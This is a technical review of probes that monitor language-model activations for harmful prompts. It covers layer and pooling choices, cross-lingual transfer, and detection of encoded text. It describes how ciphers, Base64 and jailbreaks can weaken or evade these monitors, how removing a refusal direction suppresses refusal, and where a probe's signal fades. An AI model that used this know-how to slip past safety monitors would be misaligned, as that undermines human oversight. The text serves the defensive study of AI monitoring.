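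*A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that probes predicting task difficulty were most accurate within one language at deeper layers, but transferred best to other languages at shallower layers. Choosing the layer by same-language accuracy substantially reduced transfer, while the best layer for transfer was still nearly the best for the original language. If harmfulness probes behave the same way, choosing a layer on English validation data will tend to select one too deep for good transfer to other languages.

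*How Alignment Routes* (2026) provides some evidence about the last step, preparing the output, from politically sensitive prompts. Qwen3-8B begins to route these prompts towards a refusal at layer 17, and later layers amplify the signal. Signs of refusal words appeared only after those layers. A probe in the last layers may therefore pick up the coming answer as well as the meaning of the prompt.

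### OmniGuard and the U-Score

OmniGuard picks its layer by how closely translations align there, without using any harmfulness labels. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, give each layer a Universality Score, or U-Score:

U = average of cos(E(eᵢ), E(lᵢ)) over all i − average of cos(E(eᵢ), E(lⱼ)) over all i ≠ j

Here eᵢ is an English sentence, lᵢ is its translation, and E is the average activation over a sentence's tokens at that layer. The first term measures how similar translations are, and the second measures how similar unrelated sentences are.

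For two English sentences and their translations, if the matching pairs have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 and the mismatched pairs have 0.6 and 0.5, then U = 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30. At another layer, the matching pairs might average 0.95 and the mismatched pairs 0.93. Translations are closer together there, but so are the mismatched pairs, so U is only 0.02.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the score for 53 natural languages, including English, peaked at layer 57 of 80. It was much lower at every layer for 20 ciphers, such as shifted alphabets and Base64, which writes data as letters, digits and symbols.

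The probe averages the layer-57 activations over all tokens and passes the result to a small neural network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. It is trained on 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, translated into 28 other natural languages and eight ciphers. Another 24 natural languages and 12 ciphers appear only in the tests.

Verma and colleagues report that OmniGuard is 86.2% accurate on natural languages and 73.1% on ciphers. These averages are hard to interpret because five of the seven translated benchmarks seem to contain only harmful prompts. A comparison classifier that flags almost nothing scores close to 0% on those five and about 50% on the other two. A classifier that flagged everything would therefore average about 86% across the seven, while OmniGuard averages 84.9%. OmniGuard's scores of 76.7% and 75.1% on the two benchmarks that include benign text are better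 evidence that it can tell harmful from benign.

The same problem affects the comparison on ciphers. AegisGuard, a separate safety classifier, scored 83.2% in its stricter version, ten points above OmniGuard, but it may flag most enciphered text whether or not it is harmful. OmniGuard's reported averages are also inconsistent. Weighting its 86.2% on natural languages and 73.1% on ciphers by the number of languages in each group gives 82.6% overall, but the reported figure is 84.9%. The same calculation reproduces the reported averages of several other classifiers.

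Results on languages left out of training are more relevant to transfer. On these languages, including ciphers, Verma and colleagues report 81.9% for OmniGuard and 75.1% for PolyGuard, a multilingual safety classifier that they fine-tuned on the same 37 languages. These results come from the same seven benchmarks, so false alarms again have little effect on the scores.

The comparison of layers avoids most of this problem because all four of its datasets contain benign text. The averages below are recalculated from the individual results, since three of the printed ones don't match their rows:

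| Layer | Thai tweets | Ukrainian posts | Jigsaw comments, translated | Toxic Text, translated | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.1 | 65.5 | 67.0 | 61.9 | 64.1 |
| 57 | 68.7 | 73.1 | 76.8 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
| 75 | 65.2 | 66.4 | 70.7 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| Last | 63.1 | 51.2 | 61.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 |

Layer 57 performs best on every dataset, and the last layer is close to chance on Ukrainian. These results support avoiding both ends of the model. They are weaker evidence about the U-Score itself, because the study didn't test any other layer near 57. Verma and colleagues also didn't test layer 31, which McKenzie and colleagues chose for the same model using English data.

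### Prompted and sparse-autoencoder probes on non-English text

Tillman and Mossing fixed the layer at 75% of GPT-4o's depth and varied how the probe uses the tokens. They trained probes for harassment and violence on the English part of a set of 2,610 expert-labelled passages, then tested them on English and non-English passages.

The comparison covered three main probe designs. The plain probe reads the last token of the passage, and the prompted probe reads the end of a question added after the passage. The third uses a sparse autoencoder, which represents each token's activation as a combination of features, typically about 64 of its 512,000. Many of these features stand for recognisable concepts. The probe takes each feature's largest value in the passage and uses the 1,000 features that differ most between the two classes.

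On familiar data, the sparse-autoencoder probe did better than the plain one. But among probes with the same AUROC on English, the sparse-autoencoder probes did worse on other languages than the plain probes, while the prompted probes held up relatively well. Tillman and Mossing show these results only as graphs, without numerical values. The comparison doesn't show which design has the highest AUROC on non-English text, since a probe with a higher AUROC on English can drop further and still match the others.

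The loss may occur because some features chosen on English passages respond to English words. The prompted probe instead makes the model represent the relevant judgement at one token, whatever the language of the passage. Tillman and Mossing didn't test this explanation for the loss.

Taking the maximum of each raw activation coordinate, without the autoencoder, lowered performance even on familiar data. They argue that this kind of pooling makes sense only when individual coordinates are meaningful, as autoencoder features often are. However, Llorente-Saguer got good results from raw maxima on English prompts.

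### Shifted scores, weaker signals and new directions

A probe can fail in a new language for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose that an English probe gives benign prompts an average score of 0 and harmful prompts an average of 6, with a threshold of 3. Scores within each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows three things that could happen in a new language:

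| Change | Average scores, benign and harmful | Harmful prompts caught at the old threshold | AUROC of the English direction | AUROC of a direction fitted in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shift down | −4 and 2 | 16% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The signal is weaker | 0 and 1 | 2% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| The signal is in another direction | 0 and 1 | 2% | 0.76 | 1.00 |

If the new language only shifts the probe's scores, a new threshold is enough. If the signal has moved to another direction, the designer can retrain the probe on the new language, but if the signal is weaker at that layer and position, retraining there won't help. The designer can distinguish the last two cases only by fitting a probe on the new language.

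*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) proposes testing an English probe on other languages at every layer and treating lower confidence as a sign that each language has its own representation. But in this example, all three changes would lower the probe's confidence.

### Low-resource languages with easy negatives

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, 2026) tested 23 languages, including the low-resource languages Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. For each of three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), they computed one harmfulness direction by averaging final-token activations in ten high-resource languages.

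The refusal rate for harmful prompts was 87.9% in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores, so a threshold set on other languages could miss them.

This looks mostly like a shift. One or two labelled examples of each class were often enough to improve the threshold. With so few examples, resetting the threshold usually worked better than fitting a new direction, although new directions improved with more examples. Aziz and colleagues also tried ten directions from the high-resource languages, which classified prompts better than the single direction. This classifier matched or beat a version of OmniGuard they fine-tuned on the same examples.

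Calibration on one low-resource language sometimes carried over to others. For Gemma, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.912 on the calibration language and 0.908 on the other low-resource languages. For Llama, it fell from 0.804 to 0.628.

Detecting harm also didn't guarantee refusal. Even when the classifier was used to decide when to add the harmfulness direction, Qwen still answered some harmful prompts, 68% of which the classifier had correctly flagged. A monitor that blocked flagged prompts directly would have stopped that 68%.

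These tests used harmless prompts from Alpaca. A probe can distinguish these from the harmful prompts by topic and style, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the model's representation of harm persists after translation.

### Hard negatives

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the test with XSTest, whose benign prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones. They trained a last-token probe on English and tested it on nine other languages, without using any examples from those languages. These are the AUROCs for a selection of the languages:

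| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy negatives | Qwen2.5-7B, hard negatives | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The probe appears to work in every language when tested with easy negatives, but with hard negatives it is little better than guessing in Amharic. Results were similar in two model families, so the problem is probably not specific to one model.

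Poor translation could still explain part of the drop. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar scores, but AUROC on Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Overall translation quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop. However, XSTest depends on fine distinctions. If "kill the lights" becomes a phrase about literal killing, translating it back may hide the error.

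The number of tokens per word may also matter. Qwen uses about 8.2 tokens for each original English word in Telugu and 5.2 in Amharic, compared with 1.1 in Mandarin. But it uses 5.3 in Hindi, where AUROC fell by only 0.069. Nine languages were too few to separate this effect from the effect of the amount of training text.

Balani and Panda's results don't establish their conclusion that the harmfulness representation itself degrades, because they never fitted a probe on the target languages. The signal could be weaker in those languages, or it could lie in another direction. They also tested easy negatives at layer 13 of Qwen's 28 and hard negatives at layer 23, choosing each layer by its score on English. If deeper layers are more language-specific, as the difficulty study found, some of the drop may come from using layer 23. They report no results for hard negatives at layer 13 or easy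 negatives at layer 23.

Balani and Panda, citing Zhao and colleagues, say that their probe targets harmfulness and not refusal. But they add the chat template with an empty assistant turn and read the final token, which appears to be part of the template. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates harmfulness at that position. Reading the last content token instead might give a different result in the same languages.

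(The paper is also inconsistent about XSTest. It labels 200 contrast prompts as harmful but describes them as safe requests. In XSTest itself, the 200 contrast prompts are unsafe and the other 250 prompts are safe.)

### Is the refusal direction shared?

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) compared refusal directions in 14 languages. Directions from languages in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests were roughly parallel, and removing the English direction suppressed refusal in the other languages. However, harmful and harmless prompts were often poorly separated outside English, so parallel directions don't guarantee good detection.

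Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the share of harmful requests in jailbreak prompts that the model answered, and a silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones:

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score | Direction compared with English |
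|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | Closely aligned |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | Diverges |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | Diverges |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | Diverges |

Ivanova found that the English direction controls refusal in Bashkir and Tajik better than each language's own direction does. This is evidence against the first impression that the signal in these languages has moved to another direction. Adding the English direction reduced the share of requests answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction had no effect on Tajik prompts, and removing the Bashkir direction made the model answer fewer Bashkir prompts instead of more.

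A weak signal explains this better than a strong signal in a new place. When the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ only slightly, noise has a large effect on the direction of that difference, so the estimated directions can diverge even if the languages share the same weak signal. These results measure refusal at one layer and one template position, the fourth token from the end, so they don't rule out a stronger harmfulness signal at the last content token or in another layer.

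### Encodings the model can and can't read

An encoding may replace letters with other characters, reorder them or turn them into numbers. In plain text, "bomb" is available to the probe from the first layer, at its own token. In an encoded prompt, the model first has to decode the word, so its meaning should appear only after some layers and only at tokens that come after enough of the encoded text to identify it. If the model can't decode the text, the meaning should not appear in any activation, so no choice of layer or pooling rule should recover it.

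He et al. tested the last prediction with five character ciphers and their windowed probe, which uses all layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Before fine-tuning, the model couldn't read the ciphers, and the probe's AUROC was about 0.60. After they fine-tuned the model on the ciphers and left the probe unchanged, AUROC rose to as much as 0.989, compared with 0.999 on plain text. A probe trained on plain text evidently can detect harm in decoded text. This also suggests that decoding restores the signal in much the same directions as in plain text. However, the fine-tuning could have changed more than the model's ability to decode.

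An AUROC of 0.60 for unreadable text is above chance, but differences in length or format between harmful and benign examples could produce that result, and OmniGuard's cipher results, even if the model didn't understand the text. Verma and colleagues found that detection was generally better in languages where Llama could also classify sentiment, but it was fairly accurate in some where sentiment classification was near chance. Many of the benchmarks contain only harmful examples, so a tendency to flag strange text could explain those cases. OmniGuard's image version, which uses another model, caught only 0.4% of harmful requests shown as Base64 text in a picture.

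Models differ in which encodings they can read. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* tested four models of seven or eight billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and none could decode Base64. All four could usually read homoglyphs (look-alike characters from other alphabets), and three could read mathematical bold letters. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports that Llama-3.1-8B can't decode Base64. But Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B gave harmful answers to 21% and 18% of Base64 requests, so they must have decoded at least some of them. A probe's failure on Base64 in a small model is therefore weak evidence that a probe would fail in a larger one.

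Even readable encodings can mislead a probe that relies on refusal. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful and 10% of benign prompts in plain text, but 99% of both when they contained homoglyphs. Most of the change came from the instructions that announce an encoding, since the model refused 83% of benign prompts when those instructions were added to ordinary text. An end-of-turn probe could therefore flag nearly every encoded prompt and still score well on a test that included only harmful ones.

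The same researchers withdrew one of their own probe results because they had fitted the probe on the items they later scored, and it had learned to recognise individual items instead of harm. Testing a probe on encoded copies of its training prompts can lead to the same mistake.

There is less evidence on depth. *How Alignment Routes* includes a pilot with eight political prompts in Qwen3-8B. At layer 17, the enciphered sensitive prompts scored lower on a political-sensitivity direction than harmless plain-text controls. In a larger test, the model did not refuse any of 120 enciphered prompts and mostly tried to decode them or solve them as puzzles. When the researchers injected the missing signal at a single point in the model, an automated check classed 58 of the 120 answers as refusals, so the later layers could evidently still produce a refusal that the prompt alone hadn't triggered.

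If a model decodes an encoded request as it writes its answer, the plain text first appears in the answer. A probe that scores each token of the answer could then detect a request that a probe at the end of the prompt had missed. He and colleagues' probe scores every token, but it also combines all layers, so their result doesn't show which token or layer first carried the signal.

### Layer and pooling on the same languages

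No study discussed here compares several layers and several pooling rules on the same languages. Each varies one choice at most, and the teams selected their layers in different ways:

| Study | Layer and share of depth | How the team chose the layer | How the probe uses tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B: 57 (71%) | Similarity of translations | Mean of all |
| Tillman and Mossing | GPT-4o: 75% | AUROC | Last token, prompted last token, or maximum of each autoencoder feature |
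| Aziz and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B: 15 (54%); Gemma-2-9B: 20 (48%); Llama-3.1-8B: 10 (31%) | Effect on refusal of removing the direction | Last token |
| Balani and Panda, hard negatives | Qwen2.5-7B: 23 (82%); Aya-Expanse-8B: 20 (63%) | AUROC on English | Last token |

The gap matters most for low-resource languages. When a language needs many tokens per word, evidence of harm may be spread across the prompt and only partly reach the last token. Averaging or attention pooling could then recover some of it, but the last-token results can't show whether this happens. Qwen2.5-7B would be a good model for testing this, because the harmfulness direction at layer 15 worked well in low-resource languages with easy negatives, while the probe at layer 23 failed with hard negatives.

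## Experiments that combine several layers

A designer who can't tell in advance which layer will work on new text can train the probe on several layers. The extra layers may contain evidence that any single layer lacks, or they may only protect against choosing a bad one. They also give the probe more chances to learn correlations that don't hold outside the training data.

### Four ways to combine layers

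*Joining* trains one linear probe on the concatenated activations of all layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means 131,072 weights instead of 4,096. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, but a joined probe can subtract one from the other. If it puts weights v on layer l and −v on layer l−1, it computes

v·h(t, l) − v·h(t, l−1) = v·[Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)]

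which depends only on what layer l added. A probe on layer l alone can't separate that from the earlier layers' additions. This could help under shift if one layer's contribution is a cleaner sign of harm than the running total. But a linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any set of labels, so it can also fit accidental patterns in these small differences.

*Averaging* trains a separate probe at each layer and takes the mean of their scores, much as Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard does. There are no further weights to learn, so the averaging step can't overfit. The benefit depends on how much the layers' errors differ. If each of L scores has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

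σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/L]

With 32 layers and a correlation of 0.9, the typical error shrinks by only 5%. With a correlation of 0.5 it shrinks by 28%.

*Learned weights* come from a second classifier trained on the layer probes' scores. It can give weak layers little or no weight, but it identifies them from the training data. If the probes were trained on the same prompts, their scores are more accurate on those prompts than on new ones, and the layers whose probes overfit the most can get the most weight.

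*Reading the sequence* means looking at how the scores change from the first layer to the last. This could reveal a jailbreak that weakens the harm signal only in late layers. Here are invented scores at four depths of a 32-layer model, where positive scores indicate harm. The learned weights, also invented, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so later layers count more.

| Prompt | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | Average | Learned weights | Highest score |
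|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Plain benign request | −1 | −3 | −4 | −4 | −3 | −3.5 | −1 |
| Jailbreak | 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Benign request with an alarming word | 1 | 3 | −2 | −4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

With a threshold of 0, the probe at layer 32 and the one with learned weights both miss the jailbreak, and the average barely catches it. Taking the highest layer score catches it easily but also flags the benign request, because the scores rise and then fall in both cases. They fall in the jailbreak because the late layers have lost evidence of harm, and in the benign request because those layers have corrected a misreading. A sequence model has to learn this difference from the jailbreaks in its training data, and a new jailbreak may produce a different pattern.

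### Anthropic's all-layer probe

*Constitutional Classifiers++* trained its joined probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, using whole exchanges and not just prompts. Each training exchange has only one label. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same text, an ordinary loss therefore pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared part, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

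The team made two changes to the training. The first is the 16-token sliding-window mean, which gives each position t the average raw score z̄(t) of the window that ends there. The other is a softmax-weighted loss:

loss = Σ a(t) · BCE(y, σ(z̄(t))), with a(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(u)/τ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and the second sum runs over all positions u with a full window. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The temperature τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

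For example, suppose an exchange has five windows with scores of −4, −4, −4, 2 and 3. The penalty depends on its label:

| Label | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.45 | 0.08 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 2.80 |

With equal weights, the harmful exchange has the larger penalty, because the probe correctly gave low scores to its opening. Softmax weighting almost removes that penalty but more than doubles the penalty for the harmless exchange, where one false alarm would cut off a legitimate answer. The softmax here weights the losses during training, whereas in attention pooling it weights the token scores.

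The team tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people offered bounties to break the safeguards, had sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information. The exchanges came only from people whose attacks the team had never used in training. Nobody had adapted the attacks to this probe, and the team cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. It set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat. An attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged the exchange at any point, even if the model had already given part of a harmful answer, so the team notes that the results may understate the success of attacks.

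About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers, and more succeeded with every smaller number of layers. The text doesn't explain how the team chose the layers for the smaller sets, so the comparison may not include the best single layer. If the 1.4% refers to all 7,000 exchanges, about 100 attacks succeeded. Many of these probably share an author or a technique, which makes small differences between probes less reliable than that count suggests.

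Both training changes also helped, as attacks succeeded most often with neither and least often with both. A smoothing window of about 16 tokens worked best, while no smoothing and much wider windows did worse. Training on the highest score so far did worse than using the softmax-weighted loss, possibly because it adjusts the probe only through the top-scoring position. The team compared all these settings on the same jailbreaks it used for its reported results, so the chosen settings may do slightly worse on new attacks.

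The finished probe stopped more attacks than a small separate classifier and almost as many as a larger one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more benign scientific questions. These false positives can go unnoticed when the threshold is set on WildChat, because few ordinary conversations involve laboratory chemistry or biology.

Red-teamers also tested the probe through live attacks on the full two-stage system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. This is stronger evidence about adaptive attackers than the static test, but it doesn't show what the extra layers contributed, because the earlier systems in the comparison had no probe and the team reports no red-teaming of a version with fewer layers.

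Extra layers add little computation once the probe is in use. For a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the team estimates that the probe needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with four billion parameters. Training is harder because the activations take up so much storage. Moving saved activations took far longer than recomputing them, so the team recomputed them during training and fitted several probes at the same time.

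### The single-layer version from 2025

Anthropic's previous study used one layer, which Cunningham and colleagues don't name or describe as the best. They had little reason to expect much from combining layers, because early experiments had shown that linear probes stayed accurate up to the final layer. They applied their probes only to prompts, to detect requests about biological weapons.

The harmful test set combined about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions, some with types of disguise absent from training, and 2,500 prompts from red-teamers. The probe with an exponential moving average performed between two separate classifiers that use about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. A mean probe did worse than a classifier that uses 0.6% as much. The team trained both probes the same way, so the gap comes from how they combine tokens at test time. A third probe, which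 read the end of a suffix asking about biological harm, did about as well as the moving average but needed roughly 30 times as much compute by the team's illustrative estimates.

Cunningham and colleagues also retrained the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers of the model as a classifier and found no clear benefit from retraining more. This doesn't conflict with the later ablation, which varies how many layers the classifier can read, not how many it can change. The partly retrained classifiers had much higher loss on familiar data than fully retrained models with similar test performance, so loss on familiar data can be misleading.

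Comparing the two Anthropic studies can't isolate the effect of adding layers, because they also differ in the model, the range of weapons, the loss and the text the probe monitors.

### One layer or many on unseen benchmarks

Sim and Park (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Geometry-Lite*. They used nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and held out each of seven safety benchmarks in turn. Their baseline is the best single layer, chosen by validation on only the other six benchmarks. Every probe in the table below reads the last token of the prompt in its chat template, where the signal may include refusal as well as harmfulness.

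They compared this baseline with four multi-layer designs. Two learn how much weight to give each layer's score, which comes from a logistic regression in one design and from the difference between the average safe and unsafe activations in the other. A third feeds the change in activation between each pair of neighbouring layers to an LSTM, a small neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time.

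The fourth, Geometry-Lite, gives each layer three scores. The first compares the activation's distances to the average safe and unsafe activations, the second compares its distances to the eight nearest safe and unsafe training prompts, and the third is the logistic-regression score. It summarises each score across the layers in 13 numbers, such as the final score, the share of layers on the unsafe side and the total movement towards that side. A logistic regression then combines the 39 numbers.

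These are mean AUROCs over the nine models:

| Held-out benchmark | Best single layer | Weighted logistic scores | Weighted mean-difference scores | LSTM on changes | Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.733 | 0.742 | 0.763 |
| ToxicChat | 0.751 | 0.799 | 0.877 | 0.818 | 0.798 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.870 | 0.900 | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.903 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.937 | 0.879 | 0.862 |
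| XSTest | 0.975 | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.835 | 0.965 | 0.920 | 0.984 | 0.990 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.880 | 0.933 | 0.868 | 0.968 | 0.974 |
| Mean, held out | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.897 | 0.898 |
| Mean, familiar data | 0.941 | 0.954 | 0.911 | 0.945 | 0.955 |

The first two columns of scores give the clearest test of extra layers, because both use logistic regression at each layer. Combining layers added 0.013 on familiar data and 0.047 on held-out benchmarks. The combined probe beat the best single layer in 49 of 54 model-benchmark pairs, excluding XSTest, where most scores are close to 1.

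Part of the gain probably comes from avoiding a badly chosen layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, the layer chosen on the other benchmarks scored only 0.600 on WildJailbreak, while the weighted logistic scores reached 0.905. A different layer might have done nearly as well, but Sim and Park don't report the best layer for each held-out benchmark, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the extra evidence and how much from avoiding a bad choice. Both benefits matter to a designer who can't see the new data either.

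The mean-difference design is harder to interpret because it changed both the number of layers and how each one was scored. It beat the best single layer by 0.126 on ToxicChat, but Sim and Park didn't test a single-layer mean-difference probe on held-out benchmarks, so the gain may come mostly from the scoring method rather than from combining layers.

### How extra inputs can overfit

Sim and Park also tested Geometry-Lite's three layer scores separately. The table compares results on familiar data with results on BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, the three benchmarks they had designated as hard before comparing methods. Every row uses all layers.

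| Scores used | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, hard benchmarks held out | TPR at 5% FPR, hard benchmarks held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class averages | 0.883 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Logistic regression | 0.950 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

Of the three scores, distance to class averages does worst on familiar data but best on the hard held-out benchmarks. Adding the other two raises AUROC by 0.072 on familiar data. On the hard benchmarks, it lowers AUROC by 0.016 and detection at a 5% false positive rate by more than eight percentage points. Across all seven held-out benchmarks, however, the three scores together do better than distance to class averages alone, with an AUROC of 0.898 compared with 0.874.

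The likely reason is that logistic regression fits the training benchmarks too closely. Sim and Park measured the gap between the average safe and unsafe scores in late layers, relative to the spread within each class. For logistic regression, the gap fell from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on the hard held-out ones. For mean differences, it fell from 1.06 to 0.95. Logistic regression can use any direction that helps separate the training prompts, including one that only identifies their source. The mean difference can also reflect the source of the prompts, but it can't give a small difference extra weight to improve the fit.

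Combining many layers also helps less on difficult prompts when the threshold is strict. At a 1% false positive rate, the weighted logistic scores caught 38.5% of unsafe prompts across all familiar data, compared with 34.1% for the best single layer. On the hard benchmarks, they caught 18.7%, compared with 20.0% for the single layer, even though those benchmarks were in the training data. When the hard benchmarks were left out of training, Geometry-Lite caught 9.7%.

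### Position or movement across depth

Geometry-Lite can also help test whether the shape of the sequence matters. Sim and Park divided its 39 numbers into three groups, which describe the level of the scores, their movement from layer to layer, and the shape of the path, such as where it first crosses to the unsafe side. On held-out benchmarks, the level alone had a mean AUROC of 0.898, the same as all 39 numbers together. Movement alone had 0.795 and shape alone 0.776. On familiar data, adding movement and shape to the level corrected 108 of 23,481 predictions and made 62 correct ones wrong.

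The LSTM seems to contradict this, since it reads only changes between layers and still scored 0.897. But the changes add up to a position:

h(L) − h(1) = [h(2) − h(1)] + [h(3) − h(2)] + … + [h(L) − h(L−1)]

An LSTM can keep a running total, so it can largely reconstruct where the activation ended up. It also takes full vectors as input, while Geometry-Lite's movement numbers measure changes in a single score. The LSTM's success is therefore weak evidence that a characteristic movement identifies harmful prompts.

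The weak results for movement may also depend on the data. Most of the benchmarks contain plain requests, whose scores may stay on one side of the decision boundary across layers. Movement would matter more for jailbreaks that affect some layers but not others. The LSTM and Geometry-Lite did best on WildJailbreak, the only benchmark here built around disguised requests, but there are no separate results for level, movement and shape there.

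### Learning where to look in the whole grid

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* trains probes to combine both tokens and layers. Each probe first combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combines the layer vectors into a final vector for a linear classifier. The paper tests simple pooling, an attention gate that gives each token or layer vector one weight, and multi-head self-attention, which also compares the tokens or layer vectors with each other. Each probe uses the same method for both steps.

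All three use Llama-3.2-3B, and the scores are F1 on ToxicChat. The last column gives the scores under distribution shift, where training used only WildGuardMix, a mixture of about 89,000 safety examples.

| Method | Trained weights | Trained on ToxicChat | Trained on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | 3,000 | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| Attention gate | 100,000 | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 |

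The probe with the most weights lost the least when the dataset changed, 11.6 points compared with 20.2 for simple pooling. Average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, gave the same order under shift, from 0.565 for pooling to 0.798 for self-attention. So a larger probe doesn't necessarily transfer worse when its training data is large and varied. The transfer test covers only one pair of datasets, though, and the team doesn't report how much its results varied between training runs.

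The study has no matching single-layer probe. The closest comparison is ShieldHead, a classifier attached to the final layer, which scored 64.3 with Llama-3.1-8B and 67.7 with Gemma-2-27B. The final layer is a conventional choice but not necessarily the best, and ShieldHead also differs in its model and training. The token and layer methods also changed together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using more layers.

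The gate's layer weights suggest that evidence is spread over depth. For toxic prompts that the probe classified correctly, layers 17 to 28 had above-average weight, and no single layer dominated. But the formula partly guarantees this. The gate computes a score tanh(w·x), which always lies between −1 and 1, and then applies a softmax. With 28 layers plus the initial token embeddings, the largest possible weight for one of them is

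e / (e + 28·e⁻¹) ≈ 0.21

The same formula limits a single token in a 100-token prompt to about 7% of the weight, so the gate can't concentrate on a short harmful phrase the way the attention pooling described earlier can. This may help explain why self-attention did better.

The weights also depend on the prompt. When the probe misclassified toxic prompts as benign, it put most of the weight on layer 28, much as it did for benign prompts. An attack might therefore fool this kind of probe both by changing the activations in some layers and by shifting the weight towards those layers.

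### Does the harm signal keep growing with depth?

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports a harm projection that keeps rising up to layer 32, but a probe may not work best there. The projection scales with the length of the activation, which can grow as layers add to the residual stream. Suppose the average projection of harmful prompts is 2 at one layer and 10 at a later one, benign prompts average 0 at both, and the standard deviation within each class grows from 1 to 8. The harmful average is five times as large at the later layer, but AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.81.

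Measured separation seems to plateau across layers rather than rise steadily. For the models in *Geometry-Lite*, final-layer probes had a mean AUROC of 0.933 on familiar data, compared with 0.941 for the best single layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average scores of safe and unsafe BeaverTails prompts separated early and stayed apart. These results agree with the early Anthropic experiments, in which probes stayed accurate up to the final layer.

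Counting individual neurons gives a third result. *Tripwire* (2026) selected 2,500 safety-related neurons in each of three models and found almost none in the early layers. The count peaked at layers 12 to 16 in Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 and at layers 15 to 21 in Qwen2.5-7B. These counts suggest where the model computes the signal, which may not be where a probe can best read it. A late layer with few such neurons can still be good for probing, because the residual stream preserves much of what earlier layers added.

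Jailbreaks may change how signs of harm develop across layers. Liu, He and colleagues argue in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* that these signs often appear in intermediate layers and then weaken in later ones, as the model's tendency to follow instructions takes over. The signs could still strengthen steadily across layers for plain harmful requests. This would explain why a probe on a late layer can perform very well in validation but fail on an attack.

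### Selecting layers and neurons

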